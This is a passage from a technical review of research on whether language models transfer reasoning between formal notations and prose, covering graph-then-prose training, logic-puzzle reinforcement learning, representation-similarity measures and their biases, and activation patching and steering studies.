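This failure may have less to do with notation than the experiment suggests. In the graph version, the task is to find the longest path, and the code version supplies a function that finds it. In the prose version, the task is to find the *shortest time*. All three versions have the same structure and answer, but only the prose version requires the solver to realise that this time is the length of the longest path. Training on graphs could make a model excellent at finding longest paths without teaching it to look for one in a scheduling problem.

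Poor transfer could therefore occur even if the model has a path-finding mechanism that could serve both forms, because the prose question might not trigger it. A fairer comparison would include a fourth version that describes the graph in sentences, perhaps as towns joined by one-way roads, and asks for the longest route. If graph training helped with the towns question but not the salad question, the model would be failing to recognise the salad question as a path problem. If it helped with neither, the model would be having trouble with the prose itself.

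### Graphs first, then prose

Lin and colleagues' remedy was to train on graphs first and then on prose. They tested it mainly with GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Accuracy on prose |
|---|---|
| Graph 40 steps, then prose 40 steps | 0.782 |
| Prose 80 steps | 0.698 |
| Prose 40 steps | 0.538 |
| Graph and code together, then prose | 0.533 |
| Prose 40 steps, then graph 40 steps | 0.431 |
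| Graph and prose interleaved, 40 steps | 0.382 |
| Code 40 steps, then prose 40 steps | 0.382 |

Replacing half of the prose training with graph training raised the score from 0.698 to 0.782, a statistically significant gain that matched GPT-4o's score without special training. The benefit of graph training appeared only once the model had also trained on prose, so a transfer ratio measured straight after graph training would not have shown it. Psychologists use a similar measure, called savings, to test whether someone relearns apparently forgotten material faster than new material.

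One example suggests what training on graphs contributed. To mow a lawn, the owner must fetch the mower, check the fuel and the parts, start the engine and mow. Checking the parts takes 15 minutes and checking the fuel takes five. The model trained only on prose correctly set out to find the critical path, but it followed the branch through the fuel check and answered 75 minutes. The model trained on graphs and then prose worked out both branches, compared them and correctly answered 85. Training on prose had apparently led it to use the search it had practised on graphs. This would be a form of routing, but nobody examined the model's activations to check.

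The order of training mattered a great deal. The model scored 0.431 when trained on prose and then on graphs, compared with 0.538 after 40 steps of prose alone. Mechanisms that shared no parameters would not have interfered like this. But the interference doesn't prove that the mechanisms were the same, because training one skill can damage a different skill that uses some of the same parameters.

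Interleaving graphs and prose also did badly, scoring 0.382. But that run lasted 40 steps, so the model may have trained less on each form than it would have in two separate stages of 40 steps each.

Training on code first did not help, apparently because the model learned code slowly, reaching only 0.338 after 40 steps. Training on graphs first helped with code as well as with prose. Training on graphs and then code gave 0.787 on code problems, compared with 0.373 for training on code alone over the same 80 steps. The procedure may simply be easier to learn from graphs, whatever form comes next.

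The remedy also depended on reinforcement learning. With plain fine-tuning, two passes through the graph problems followed by two through the prose problems scored 0.249, barely above the 0.244 from four passes through the prose problems. On OLMo-2-7B, graph training followed by prose training scored 0.631 on ordinary prose, against 0.613 for prose training alone. The difference was larger, 0.569 against 0.431, on test problems in African American English, which was in neither run's training data.

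Some of these differences may come from variation between training runs. The significance tests measure whether two trained models differ on the test problems, not whether repeating the training would give the same result. After 40 steps of prose training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower (0.471) than the smaller Qwen model (0.538), so this variation may be considerable.

### Transfer as analogy

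Lin and colleagues interpret successful transfer as *generative analogy*, in which a learner carries a structure of relations from one domain to another. For example, someone who has learned that the longest path through a graph determines the total time can notice that a set of steps with ordering rules has the same structure.

To test this, they scored the similarity of each pair of problems based on the underlying graphs, regardless of the question's form. Overlap in step times counted for 40% of the score and overlap in the pattern of arrows for 60%. They then compared two predictors of success on a test problem. One was the number of sufficiently similar training problems the model had learned to solve, which matters if the model learns from frequency. The other was how similar one of the closest of those problems was to the test problem, which matters if the model learns by analogy.

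Analogy was the better predictor, but both correlations were modest. For the model trained on graphs and then prose, the best correlations with success on prose were 0.265 for analogy and 0.245 for frequency, which account for about 7% and 6% of the variation. With 225 problems, the difference between the two correlations means little. The evidence for analogy is a bit stronger across settings, because its correlation stayed near 0.2 or above whether the comparison used the closest training problem or the ninth closest, while frequency did well at only one of its similarity thresholds. For the model trained only on graphs, neither predictor was related to success on prose.

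Difficulty could explain much of the correlation. Plans with three steps are easier to solve, and they also tend to have close matches in the training set because there are few ways to arrange three steps. Comparing only plans of the same size would help separate the effect of similarity from that of difficulty.

A more telling result is that the graph-then-prose model's successes on prose problems correlated more strongly with the graph-trained model's successes on graphs (0.526) than with the prose-trained model's successes on prose (0.353). We would expect this if the model was using a procedure from its graph training, though graph scores may again just be a better measure of how hard each plan is.

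Lin and colleagues say that people, by contrast, can generalise across representations after minimal exposure. They base this on earlier cognitive science research and did not test people on the planning problems used in their study. It is an open question whether someone who had practised only longest-path puzzles would immediately see how to schedule the steps of making a salad.

### Gains from logic puzzles and synthetic data

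Other researchers report that training on logic does improve reasoning elsewhere. *SynLogic* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on automatically generated logic tasks. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, nearly 10 points above Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The *SynLogic* models also nearly matched or surpassed the instruction-tuned models on mathematics, although this training included no mathematics.

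*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports a smaller gain from training on Knights and Knaves puzzles, which raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.78% to 45.75%. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knaves. A knight would not call himself a knave, so Bob is a knave. Ann's statement is therefore true, so she is a knight.

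*Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a Knights and Knaves puzzle as consisting of statements in natural language. A model that practises on these puzzles and then improves on mathematics has therefore transferred a skill from one kind of prose problem to another. Such results are not evidence that formal training improves prose reasoning. The puzzles are synthetic and have strict logical rules, but they are not formal problems in the sense used here.

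The type of puzzle also mattered more than how formal it looked. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, training on zebra puzzles, where the solver eliminates possibilities using a list of clues, and on cryptarithms, which replace the digits of a sum with letters, gave some of the largest gains on logic and the foundations of mathematics. Training on Sudoku and Kakuro, which use grids of numbers, sometimes lowered logic scores. Cryptarithms are hardly closer to ordinary prose than Sudoku is, so the difference probably depended on how closely the reasoning each puzzle required resembled the reasoning in the test, as *LogicPuzzleRL* suggests.

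Fine-tuning on synthetic data raises the same difficulty. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that training on generated problems that combine logic and numbers raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on FOLIO, whose problems are in prose, by 10.20 points. Whether this counts as formal-to-prose transfer depends on how the training problems were worded, and measuring the effect of the wording would require a matched set in the other form.

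*Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares fine-tuning on natural language with fine-tuning on several symbolic styles, and finds natural language particularly effective across a wide range of benchmarks. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' results in that training on prose prepared models better for varied tests. We would also expect this result if most of the tests were in prose.

*ProtoReasoning* (2025) trains models to solve problems converted into an unambiguously formal notation, either Prolog, a programming language based on first-order logic, or PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. Its premise is that the notation exposes a structure that many different problems share. Calculating a transfer ratio would require training one copy of a model on the Prolog versions and another on the original prose, then testing both on new prose problems.

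Formal data may also be useful much earlier in training. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a generator of symbolic problems whose answers an external solver can check. Mixing these problems into a model's original training, or into later instruction training, consistently improved reasoning without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The study leaves transfer to non-symbolic domains for future work, so its gains are not evidence that the skill transfers to problems written in prose.

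*Logic Before Language* (2026) trains models on symbolic derivations before any prose. A program generates the derivations by combining 247 patterns of formal inference, working back from a conclusion to its premises. The models learn to predict the next step of these derivations and then train on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Earlier studies of this kind generally used fewer than 10 billion tokens of text, which left it unclear whether an early advantage would last.

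*Logic Before Language* also includes control models that start with strings of matched brackets, simple procedures such as sorting, or no symbolic training. If logic did better than brackets or sorting, the benefit would have to come from something more specific than early practice with regular patterns. However, the models then learn from a vast amount of prose, so the experiment resembles Lin and colleagues' graph-then-prose training more than a direct test of transfer. A benefit would show that formal training makes prose easier to learn, but the two forms could still have separate representations.

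Han and colleagues propose a similar approach for reinforcement learning. A model would first learn to reason on synthetic tasks with a small vocabulary, then on gradually more complex ones, and finally in natural language. They offer the move to natural language as a hypothesis, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that it would need a good deal of training in prose.

### Lean proofs and informal mathematics

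Mathematics should be a good place to look for transfer, because mathematicians have written many proofs both in prose and in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The available results mostly concern transfer from prose to Lean rather than the reverse.

*LEAP* (2026) tests models on Lean versions of 60 olympiad-style problems. Gemini models are strong at this kind of mathematics in prose, but Gemini 3.1 Pro proved only 20.0% of the easier problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones in Lean, even with 128 attempts at each. Supplying a correct prose proof did not increase the number of problems it solved, which suggests that finding the proof was not the main obstacle. The model evidently had trouble expressing the argument in Lean, which requires knowing Lean's library and syntax as well as the mathematics.

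Training in Lean can reduce that difficulty. Khaitan (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, collected 4,076 examples of how a faithful Lean version must differ from its prose source. Training on Lean from real research projects raised the share of complete Lean proofs from 11% to 20%. Neither *LEAP* nor Khaitan's study trains a model on Lean proofs and then tests it on mathematics in prose, so neither gives a formal-to-prose transfer ratio. A good test would also include the control for answer format, since a model that has just learned to write Lean may keep writing it when asked for an answer in English.

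### How training can produce separate copies

Weak transfer would be less surprising if ordinary training tended to create separate mechanisms. Howe and Wingate trained small models on the same English text in several disjoint vocabularies, and their experiments show how this separation can happen and what its drawbacks are.

A model that learns each form separately needs more data. Suppose that 1% of a model's training text presents deductions in logical notation, and that the model learns nothing about this notation from the other 99%. It would then need 100 times as much text as a model trained only on formal deductions to get the same number of them. In practice, the amount of training needed grew with the number of vocabularies. At one point in training, a 42-million-parameter model with eight vocabularies had taken five times as many steps as a model with one vocabulary to reach the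 same quality of prediction.

The other drawback is lost capacity, the amount that a model of a given size can learn. Howe and Wingate used a second vocabulary for half of a model's training data and varied what that half contained. The model's predictions for the first vocabulary got worse when that half contained more English or Russian, but not when it contained random tokens. The model used capacity on any data with a structure it could learn, including a second copy of English.

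As described earlier, translations between vocabularies did little to merge the copies unless there were many vocabularies. In Howe and Wingate's smaller models, the improvement came abruptly at eight vocabularies, which they call a phase transition. With strong weight decay, a training penalty that pulls parameters towards zero, it came at six if three-quarters of the data were translations. With five vocabularies, weight decay made no difference.

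Howe and Wingate also tried to merge the copies by rewarding the model for producing similar middle-layer activations for the same text in different vocabularies. This removed 83 to 84% of the extra prediction error with six or eight vocabularies and 26% with four, but had no measurable benefit with two. Both remedies failed with two vocabularies, which is discouraging because that case is the closest to a model that learns formal notation and prose.

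Howe and Wingate are not certain why more vocabularies help. One possibility is that a model has room for two separate copies, but eight take up so much of its capacity that it does better by merging them. The effect of weight decay fits this idea, since keeping redundant copies increases the penalty.

They also found related problems without invented vocabularies. They generated facts about 15,000 fictional people and presented them as both short biographies and questions with answers. A model trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. When it also trained on questions and answers that used a separate vocabulary, its recall from biographies fell to 51.5%. With an ordinary shared vocabulary it fell to 18.8%, although the model answered nearly all of the questions correctly. The two formats interfered with each other more when they shared words, and sharing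 words did not lead the model to store each fact only once.

These figures are not reliable predictions for a large commercial model. The experiments used models of at most about a billion parameters, most of the training runs were not repeated, and Howe and Wingate acknowledge that the effect may disappear at larger scales.

### New symbols in a familiar pattern

The tendency towards separate copies seems to conflict with how well transformers apply a pattern to names they have never seen. For example, a model that can deduce things about wugs can usually do the same for feps. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a simple transformer can learn to do this, and the conditions of the theorem help explain why this ability does not guarantee transfer between forms.

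They consider tasks built from templates. A template is a string with some fixed tokens and some placeholders, and it comes with a number as its label. A deduction about wugs might follow this template, where Greek letters mark the placeholders:

> Every α is a β. γ is an α. Is γ a β?

The template's label could be +1, for "yes". A similar template with "γ is a δ" in the middle would have the label −1, because nothing then follows about β. Each training example is a template with its placeholders filled by different symbols. The test uses the same templates with symbols that never appeared in training, so the model can't succeed by remembering particular symbols.

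In words, the theorem says that a sufficiently wide transformer, trained on enough varied examples, will give nearly the right label to any string that fits one of the templates, even when its symbols are new. The error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a small probability of failure that one chooses in advance, and C and c are constants that depend on the task and the model. The remaining quantity, ρ, measures the variety of the symbols. It is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol appears among the fillers of a template.

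If a template has one placeholder and 1,000 names are equally likely to fill it, then ρ is 1,000 and the second term is about 0.03C. Halving that term takes 4,000 names. Adding more examples does not make up for using too few names. A million examples that reuse the same ten names would make the first term tiny but leave the second at about 0.32C.

The theorem has several conditions. There must be a finite number of templates, and no string may fit two of them, because such a string would have no single correct label. Each template must end with a special marker token. The transformer has one layer, and the proof treats its width as infinite. Training adjusts only the final set of weights and leaves the rest at their random starting values. The feed-forward block uses a cosine function. Boix-Adserà and colleagues chose it for convenience and expect that most other functions could replace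 it.

Attention makes the result possible. It compares the tokens within a string, so it can detect that the same symbol appears in two places, whatever the symbol is. A network without attention has no such comparison built in. Suppose it is trained to label pairs as same or different, using AA, BB and AB. The new pair CC is then as unlike AA as AB, because it shares no symbol with either. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that ordinary fully connected networks fail on such tasks with any amount of data.

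The result changes when the model has to produce the new symbol itself, as it would in answering "Which animal is a dax?" with an unfamiliar name. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that, early in training, a simple attention model with large embeddings barely learns to copy symbols it has not seen. Adding one adjustable number to each attention head fixes this. Some heads in the trained GPT-2 resemble the modified ones, so training on ordinary text may give a model much of the same ability.

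Now take the logical version of the wug deduction. Its template is

> ∀x (α(x) → β(x)). α(γ). β(γ)?

The logical and prose templates have different fixed tokens. Under the theorem, a model trained on both templates can handle new names in both, but the theorem doesn't cover a model trained only on the logical template and tested on the prose one. The words "every" and "is" are part of the pattern rather than placeholders, so the model has to learn what they do. A model could therefore apply each template perfectly to any names and still have a transfer ratio of zero.

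This also removes the apparent conflict with Howe and Wingate. Their second vocabulary replaced every word, including the equivalents of "every" and "is", so the models could not simply fit the new tokens into patterns they already knew and had to learn the patterns again.

A good next experiment would be to train on the same problems in many notations instead of two. Howe and Wingate's phase transition suggests that this might lead a model to a common representation, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether more forms would help. Their one attempt to add a form did not help. Training on graphs and code together before prose scored 0.533, compared with 0.782 for graphs alone. But that attempt used only three forms, including prose, and Howe and Wingate's models began to merge their copies at six or eight.

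## Searching activations for a subspace common to both forms

A model might represent a formal problem and its prose version alike and still fail to apply what it learned on one to the other. A more direct way to test for shared representations is to record the model's activations on matched problems and compare them. Yuan and Su did this in spring 2026, as did Fang, Thai and Lei, and both groups reported a subspace common to the two forms. The strength of this evidence depends on how they measured similarity.

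### Three measures of similarity

Suppose a researcher records one activation for each of 54 prose problems and one for each matching formal problem. Each set forms a table with one row per problem and one column per number in the activation.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) tests whether problems that lie close together in one form also lie close together in the other. The researcher measures the distance between each pair of problems in the prose table, does the same in the formal table, and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The two tables don't need the same columns, so *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) can use RSA to compare language models with people. The researcher can also replace one of the lists with distances predicted by a hypothesis, such as 0 between two problems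 about the same concept and 1 between any other two.

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, also compares how the two forms arrange the problems, but with dot products instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give the formula for its usual, linear version:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here X and Y are the two tables after subtracting each column's average, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall size. The directions in which the activations vary most have the most influence on the score, so one or two of them alone can make it high.

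*Canonical correlation analysis*, or CCA, finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the problems. It then finds a second pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average of these correlations can serve as the score. CCA ignores how much the activations vary in each direction, so a pattern that accounts for little of the variance counts as much as one that accounts for most of it.

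CCA also needs many problems. With 54 problems and 1,600 columns, some weighting of the columns will produce almost any set of 54 values, so even unrelated tables appear perfectly correlated. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure that, like CCA, is unaffected by linear transformations becomes uninformative when each activation has at least as many numbers as there are problems. Researchers therefore usually compress the activations first.

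RSA, CKA and CCA cannot show that activations are interchangeable. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) points out that rotating either set of activations doesn't change the score on any of these measures. But a model's later layers read particular directions, so a rotated activation could be useless to them.

### Why unrelated activations can look alike

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the CKA score of two tables of unrelated random numbers. If both tables have n rows and d columns, the score is about

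d ÷ (d + n + 1)

For 54 problems and activations of 1,600 to 4,096 numbers, as in Yuan and Su's study, the formula gives a chance level between 0.97 and 0.99. The chance level for real activations is lower because they vary mainly in a limited number of directions. With 100 equally important directions it would be 0.65, and with 20 it would be 0.27. Researchers can't determine from the formula which figure applies, so they have to measure the chance level.

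A simple way to do this is to shuffle the rows of one table, which pairs each prose problem with the wrong formal problem. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled brain recordings this way, the standard CKA score between the brain and an image-recognition model hardly changed, while a corrected version fell to zero. The correction is not perfect. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a related distance that has one.

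Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use shuffling to correct any similarity measure. They shuffle the pairs many times and find the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. They set scores below this threshold to zero and rescale the rest so that a perfect match still scores 1. With a threshold of 0.70, for example, a raw score of 0.80 becomes (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.33.

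Reporting only the best layer also inflates scores, because the highest of many chance results is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by picking the best layer in every shuffle too.

The correction greatly weakened earlier evidence that vision models and language models grow more alike as they improve. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score with a vision model fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. A simpler measure, which counts how often two models give an item the same nearest neighbours, kept a correlation of about 0.85. So models may place the same items close together without arranging all the items in the same way.

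### Eighteen concepts in six forms

Yuan and Su chose 18 concepts from arithmetic, logic, relations, causation and space, such as the greatest common divisor, modus ponens and mental rotation. They wrote three examples of each and used a program to express every example in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. This produced 324 texts.

They ran the texts through five models of 1.6 to 8 billion parameters and recorded the last token's activation in every layer. These were base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions. The texts included their conclusions, such as "Therefore the ground is wet," so the models had nothing to solve. The experiment shows how the models represent a finished inference rather than how they reach one.

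Yuan and Su used RSA to test whether texts lay closer together when they shared a concept and when they shared a form. They also trained a probe to identify the concept from activations in one form and tested it on another form. The table gives the results for each model's best layer:

| Model | Correlation with concept | Correlation with form | Probe accuracy on a new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.100 | 0.430 | 32.7% |
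| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.126 | 0.501 | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.150 | 0.485 | 59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.200 | 0.529 | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.165 | 0.525 | 53.9% |

The two correlations are hard to compare because they have different maximums. About 5% of all pairs of texts share a concept, while 16% share a form. Even if every same-concept pair were closer than every other pair, the correlation with concept would be only about 0.39. The maximum for form is about 0.64.

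Probabilities are easier to interpret than raw correlations. In Mistral-7B, a random pair of texts with the same concept is closer together than a random pair with different concepts about 76% of the time (chance is 50%). A pair with the same form is closer together than a pair with different forms about 91% of the time. For GPT-2 XL, the figures are 63% and 84%. Form organises the activations more than concept does, but the difference is smaller than the correlations suggest.

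The probes score well above the 5.6% expected from guessing among 18 concepts, but a probe that identified only whether a text was about arithmetic, logic, relations, causation or space would still score about 28%, which is not far below GPT-2 XL's score. Some texts even name the concept, such as the Python version of modus ponens, which is a function called "modus_ponens". Accuracies of 50 to 60% must reflect something more specific than the subject area, but that could be characteristic words and symbols as well as the structure of the inference.

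Yuan and Su also report CKA scores of 0.76 to 0.83 between prose, code and mathematics, almost as high as the scores of 0.75 to 0.87 between human languages. These are standard CKA scores from the best layer, and they did not report scores for shuffled pairs. The scores are weak evidence of a shared representation because the chance level can be high with 54 texts per form.

### A ten-dimensional subspace

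To isolate what the forms share, Yuan and Su averaged each concept's activations over all its forms and examples, which largely cancels the differences between forms. They then used principal component analysis to find the ten directions in which the 18 averages varied most. These directions captured 85 to 87% of the variation between concepts.

Within this subspace, the texts group by concept instead of form. The correlation with concept is 0.32 to 0.37, close to the maximum of 0.39, and the correlation with form is near zero in most of the models. So ten directions can separate the concepts even though form dominates the activation as a whole. Both facts matter when comparing this study with one that found separate representations.

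Some of this success is expected because Yuan and Su used the concept labels to choose the directions. They therefore also fitted subspaces to some of the concepts and tested them on the others in three of the models. The correlation with concept was 0.28 to 0.42. If they compared the held-out texts only with one another, same-concept pairs were closer than different-concept pairs about 74 to 81% of the time. The equivalent figures for the same models are 91 to 98% for concepts used in the fitting and 63 to 76% for the full activations. The subspace evidently captures something that extends to new concepts, but much of its apparent precision comes from the fitting.

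Probe accuracy on the held-out concepts was 29 to 45%, which Yuan and Su again compare with a chance level of 5.6%. If the probe had to choose only among the held-out concepts, the chance level would be 33% for three concepts and 11% for nine. Its accuracy with three held-out concepts, 38 to 45%, would then be only a little better than guessing.

### What happens when researchers swap the ten directions

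Yuan and Su next used patching. They took the last-token activation from a text in one form, such as English, and used it to replace part of the activation for the same concept in another form, such as mathematics:

h_patched = h_target + BᵀB(h_source − h_target)

The rows of B are the ten directions, so BᵀB keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. The measure of success is token overlap, the share of the model's ten most likely next tokens that stay the same after the patch. Yuan and Su compared the ten concept directions with the ten directions in which activations vary most and with replacing the whole activation:

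| Model | Ten concept directions | Ten highest-variance directions | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.904 | 0.645 | 0.474 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.922 | 0.595 | 0.436 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.943 | 0.632 | 0.478 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.955 | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.641 | 0.465 |

Yuan and Su conclude that the subspace is "causally sufficient for cross-form reasoning". But the patch scores high when it changes the model's output little, and replacing ten of several thousand dimensions may have little effect whatever they contain. In their own control for this, swapping ten random directions preserved about 99% of the top tokens, more than swapping the concept directions did.

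They reply that random directions carry almost no information, whereas deleting the concept directions does change the model's predictions. The distinction is reasonable, but the change was small in four of the five models. On a scale where 0 means no change, deleting ten concept directions changed those models' predictions by 0.05 to 0.14, while deleting five directions associated with form changed them by 0.89 to 2.02. In GPT-2 XL, the fifth model, the figures were 0.43 and 0.70.

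The advantage over the highest-variance directions is also unsurprising. Yuan and Su picked the concept directions because texts about the same concept have similar values there. Both texts in each patch had the same concept, so the patch changed those values only slightly. The highest-variance directions mostly reflect form, so patching them changed the activation far more. A fairer control would use random directions but scale the patch to change the activation by the same amount.

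A patch is more informative when it comes from a problem with a different answer, which here would mean a text about a different concept. Without such a test, the patching results show that the swap does little harm, but not that the model reasons with what was swapped.

All five averages for the concept directions lie above their own 95% confidence intervals. Mistral-7B's average is 0.955, for example, but its interval runs from 0.91 to 0.94. The averages might come from the best layer and the intervals from several layers, but Yuan and Su don't explain the mismatch.

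### Is prose closer to mathematics than to code?

When Yuan and Su replaced the whole activation, the results depended strongly on the forms involved. Putting an activation from English into a mathematical text preserved 65 to 73% of the top tokens on average across layers, compared with only 16 to 22% for putting it into Python. They suggest that the important division is between declarative forms, which state what is true, and procedural forms, which state how to compute something.

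Token overlap may not be a good test of whether the two forms share a subspace. Each text is already complete, so the next token usually starts something new. This might be an indentation or another line of code after a line of Python, or an ordinary word after an English sentence. In the later layers, an activation from English will tend to lead to English continuations, whether or not the model represents the inference the same way in both forms.

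The results for Chinese support this explanation. English and Chinese prose are both declarative, yet putting an English activation into a Chinese text preserved only 27 to 50% of the top tokens, less than for mathematics in every model. A model predicts different next tokens when continuing a Chinese text than when continuing an English one, which would lower the overlap even if the concept were the same.

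*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) measures whether the model gets the right answer, and reaches a different conclusion about code. It reports that the model relies on a compact set of shared neurons for arithmetic in symbols, word problems and code, and that patching their activations from one form into another corrects most wrong answers. Arithmetic is a narrow kind of reasoning, and the digits are the same in each form, but this result suggests that code need not be far removed from prose and mathematics.

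### Comparing the subspace across models

Yuan and Su also claim that the subspace is universal because different models arrange the concepts similarly within it. They projected the texts onto each model's ten directions and compared pairs of models using CCA. The average correlation ranged from 0.79 for GPT-2 XL and Llama to 0.92 for the two Qwen models.

The interpretation of these figures depends on which samples are used for CCA. Eighteen centred averages span at most 17 dimensions, so any two ten-dimensional subspaces of that span share at least 10 + 10 − 17 = 3 dimensions. If Yuan and Su had run CCA on the averages, at least three of the ten correlations would automatically have been 1, and even two random subspaces would have had an average correlation of about 0.70.

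They used all 324 texts instead, which removes the guaranteed overlap but not the whole problem, because both subspaces group the same texts under the same 18 labels. The more tightly the texts cluster around their concept averages, the closer the chance level gets to 0.70. A correlation of 0.92 would still be impressive, but 0.79 might not be far above chance. Yuan and Su could find the chance level by shuffling the identities of the concepts in one model, keeping each concept's texts together, and repeating the comparison.

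They did use the 18 averages for a second comparison, based on RSA, which compares distances between concepts and gave correlations of 0.77 to 0.93. Texts about two arithmetic concepts share more words and symbols than a text about arithmetic and one about causation, so the distances in different models could correlate because the models respond to vocabulary. Comparing the models' distances with distances calculated from how often each word appears in each text would show how much correlation vocabulary alone produces.

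### From paired proofs to a steering direction

Fang and colleagues looked for directions in which prose and symbolic versions of the same argument vary together, rather than labelling concepts. They then tested whether strengthening those directions improved reasoning.

Most of their data came from PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, two sets of artificial deduction problems with proofs. A PrOntoQA proof in prose might have the steps "Mip is a flurp," "All flurps are red," and "Mip is red." In the symbolic proof, the same steps are formulas such as flurp(Mip) and red(Mip). FOLIO has no proofs, so they paired each prose problem with its translation into first-order logic.

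For each model and layer, they found the subspace in four steps:

1. They ran both versions of each proof through the model and averaged the activations over the proof's tokens, which gave one prose vector and one symbolic vector per problem.
2. They used principal component analysis to compress each set of vectors, keeping 98% of the variation.
3. They used CCA to find the 32 pairs of directions with the strongest correlations between the two sets.
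4. They converted the 32 prose directions back into directions in the residual stream and made them perpendicular to one another.

They then changed the residual stream while the model wrote its chain of thought, a technique known as *steering*. At one layer, they replaced the activation h for each new token with

h′ = h + λ‖h‖ × Ph ÷ ‖Ph‖

where Ph is the projection of h onto the subspace. The formula strengthens whatever part of the activation already lies in the subspace. The number λ sets the size of the change, so λ = 0.08 adds a vector 8% as long as the activation itself. Fang and colleagues chose the layer and λ separately for each model and benchmark, using problems outside the test set.

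They tested five instruction-tuned models. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent with plain chain of thought, then with steering, and then, in brackets, with three worked examples in the prompt instead of steering. One version of ProofWriter ("closed") counts a statement that doesn't follow from the facts as false, while the other ("open") allows it to be uncertain.

| Model | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter, closed | ProofWriter, open |
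|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 → 61.1 (60.6) | 70.6 → 75.4 (72.4) | 51.4 → 55.6 (66.4) | 50.7 → 55.3 (63.7) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.2 → 53.7 (42.4) | 50.0 → 53.4 (61.4) | 46.6 → 49.8 (56.8) | 37.1 → 38.7 (51.5) |
| Llama-2-13B | 42.9 → 45.8 (51.2) | 48.6 → 55.0 (51.2) | 54.6 → 56.6 (58.0) | 39.1 → 42.9 (42.9) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 → 65.5 (68.0) | 87.4 → 90.2 (82.8) | 71.4 → 73.8 (72.8) | 75.0 → 76.6 (71.9) |
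| Phi-3-Mini | 62.6 → 66.0 (68.0) | 59.6 → 70.6 (63.8) | 59.6 → 63.4 (69.2) | 51.1 → 56.1 (73.9) |

Steering improved accuracy in all 20 cases, by 1.6 to 11.0 points (4.3 on average). Some gains amount to only a few more problems solved, since the FOLIO test has 203 problems and the others have about 500 each, but it is very unlikely that all 20 gains are due to luck.

Prompting with three worked examples did better than steering in 11 of the 20 cases and tied with it in one. The largest difference was for Phi-3-Mini on the open version of ProofWriter, where the examples raised accuracy by 22.8 points and steering by 5.0. Examples make the prompt longer and sometimes lowered accuracy, so steering may still be useful. But it doesn't seem to give the models access to a powerful reasoning ability that ordinary prompting can't reach.

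Steering may also work partly by stopping models from repeating themselves. For Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA, chains of thought that were wrong without steering became almost ten steps shorter with it, while correct ones became about two steps longer. In one example, the unsteered model found the key fact and then kept repeating that it could not conclude anything. Fang and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so a model could gain accuracy just by finishing more often.

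### Shared logic or shared names?

CCA finds whatever varies together between the prose and symbolic proofs. Names do this perfectly, since switching from a problem about Mip to one about Polly changes the name in both versions. The logical structure varies much less, because all the PrOntoQA problems used to find the subspace require five steps. A pattern that was the same in every proof, such as applying a rule to reach the next fact, would produce no correlation, even if it was important to the reasoning.

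The contents of the subspace are consistent with this concern. Fang and colleagues measured how much of each token's activation lies in it. The share was highest for names and concept words such as "wumpus", lower for structural words, and lower still for negations and quantifiers such as "every", the logical words that determine whether a conclusion follows. Some individual directions did respond mainly to negation or quantifiers, so the subspace isn't made up only of names.

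The two versions also share some plain English. Both end by stating the answer in the same sentence, "The query is True." On PrOntoQA, the symbolic version keeps the premises and the question in prose and changes only the proof. Fang and colleagues averaged activations over the proof's tokens alone, but attention can carry information from the premises into those tokens.

The pattern across layers is also ambiguous. The two versions are closely aligned in the early layers, less so in the middle, and then more closely again in the higher layers. The early alignment probably reflects shared words, since the model has had little opportunity to reason by then. The later rise could reflect shared conclusions, or the model could again be representing particular words because it is about to predict them.

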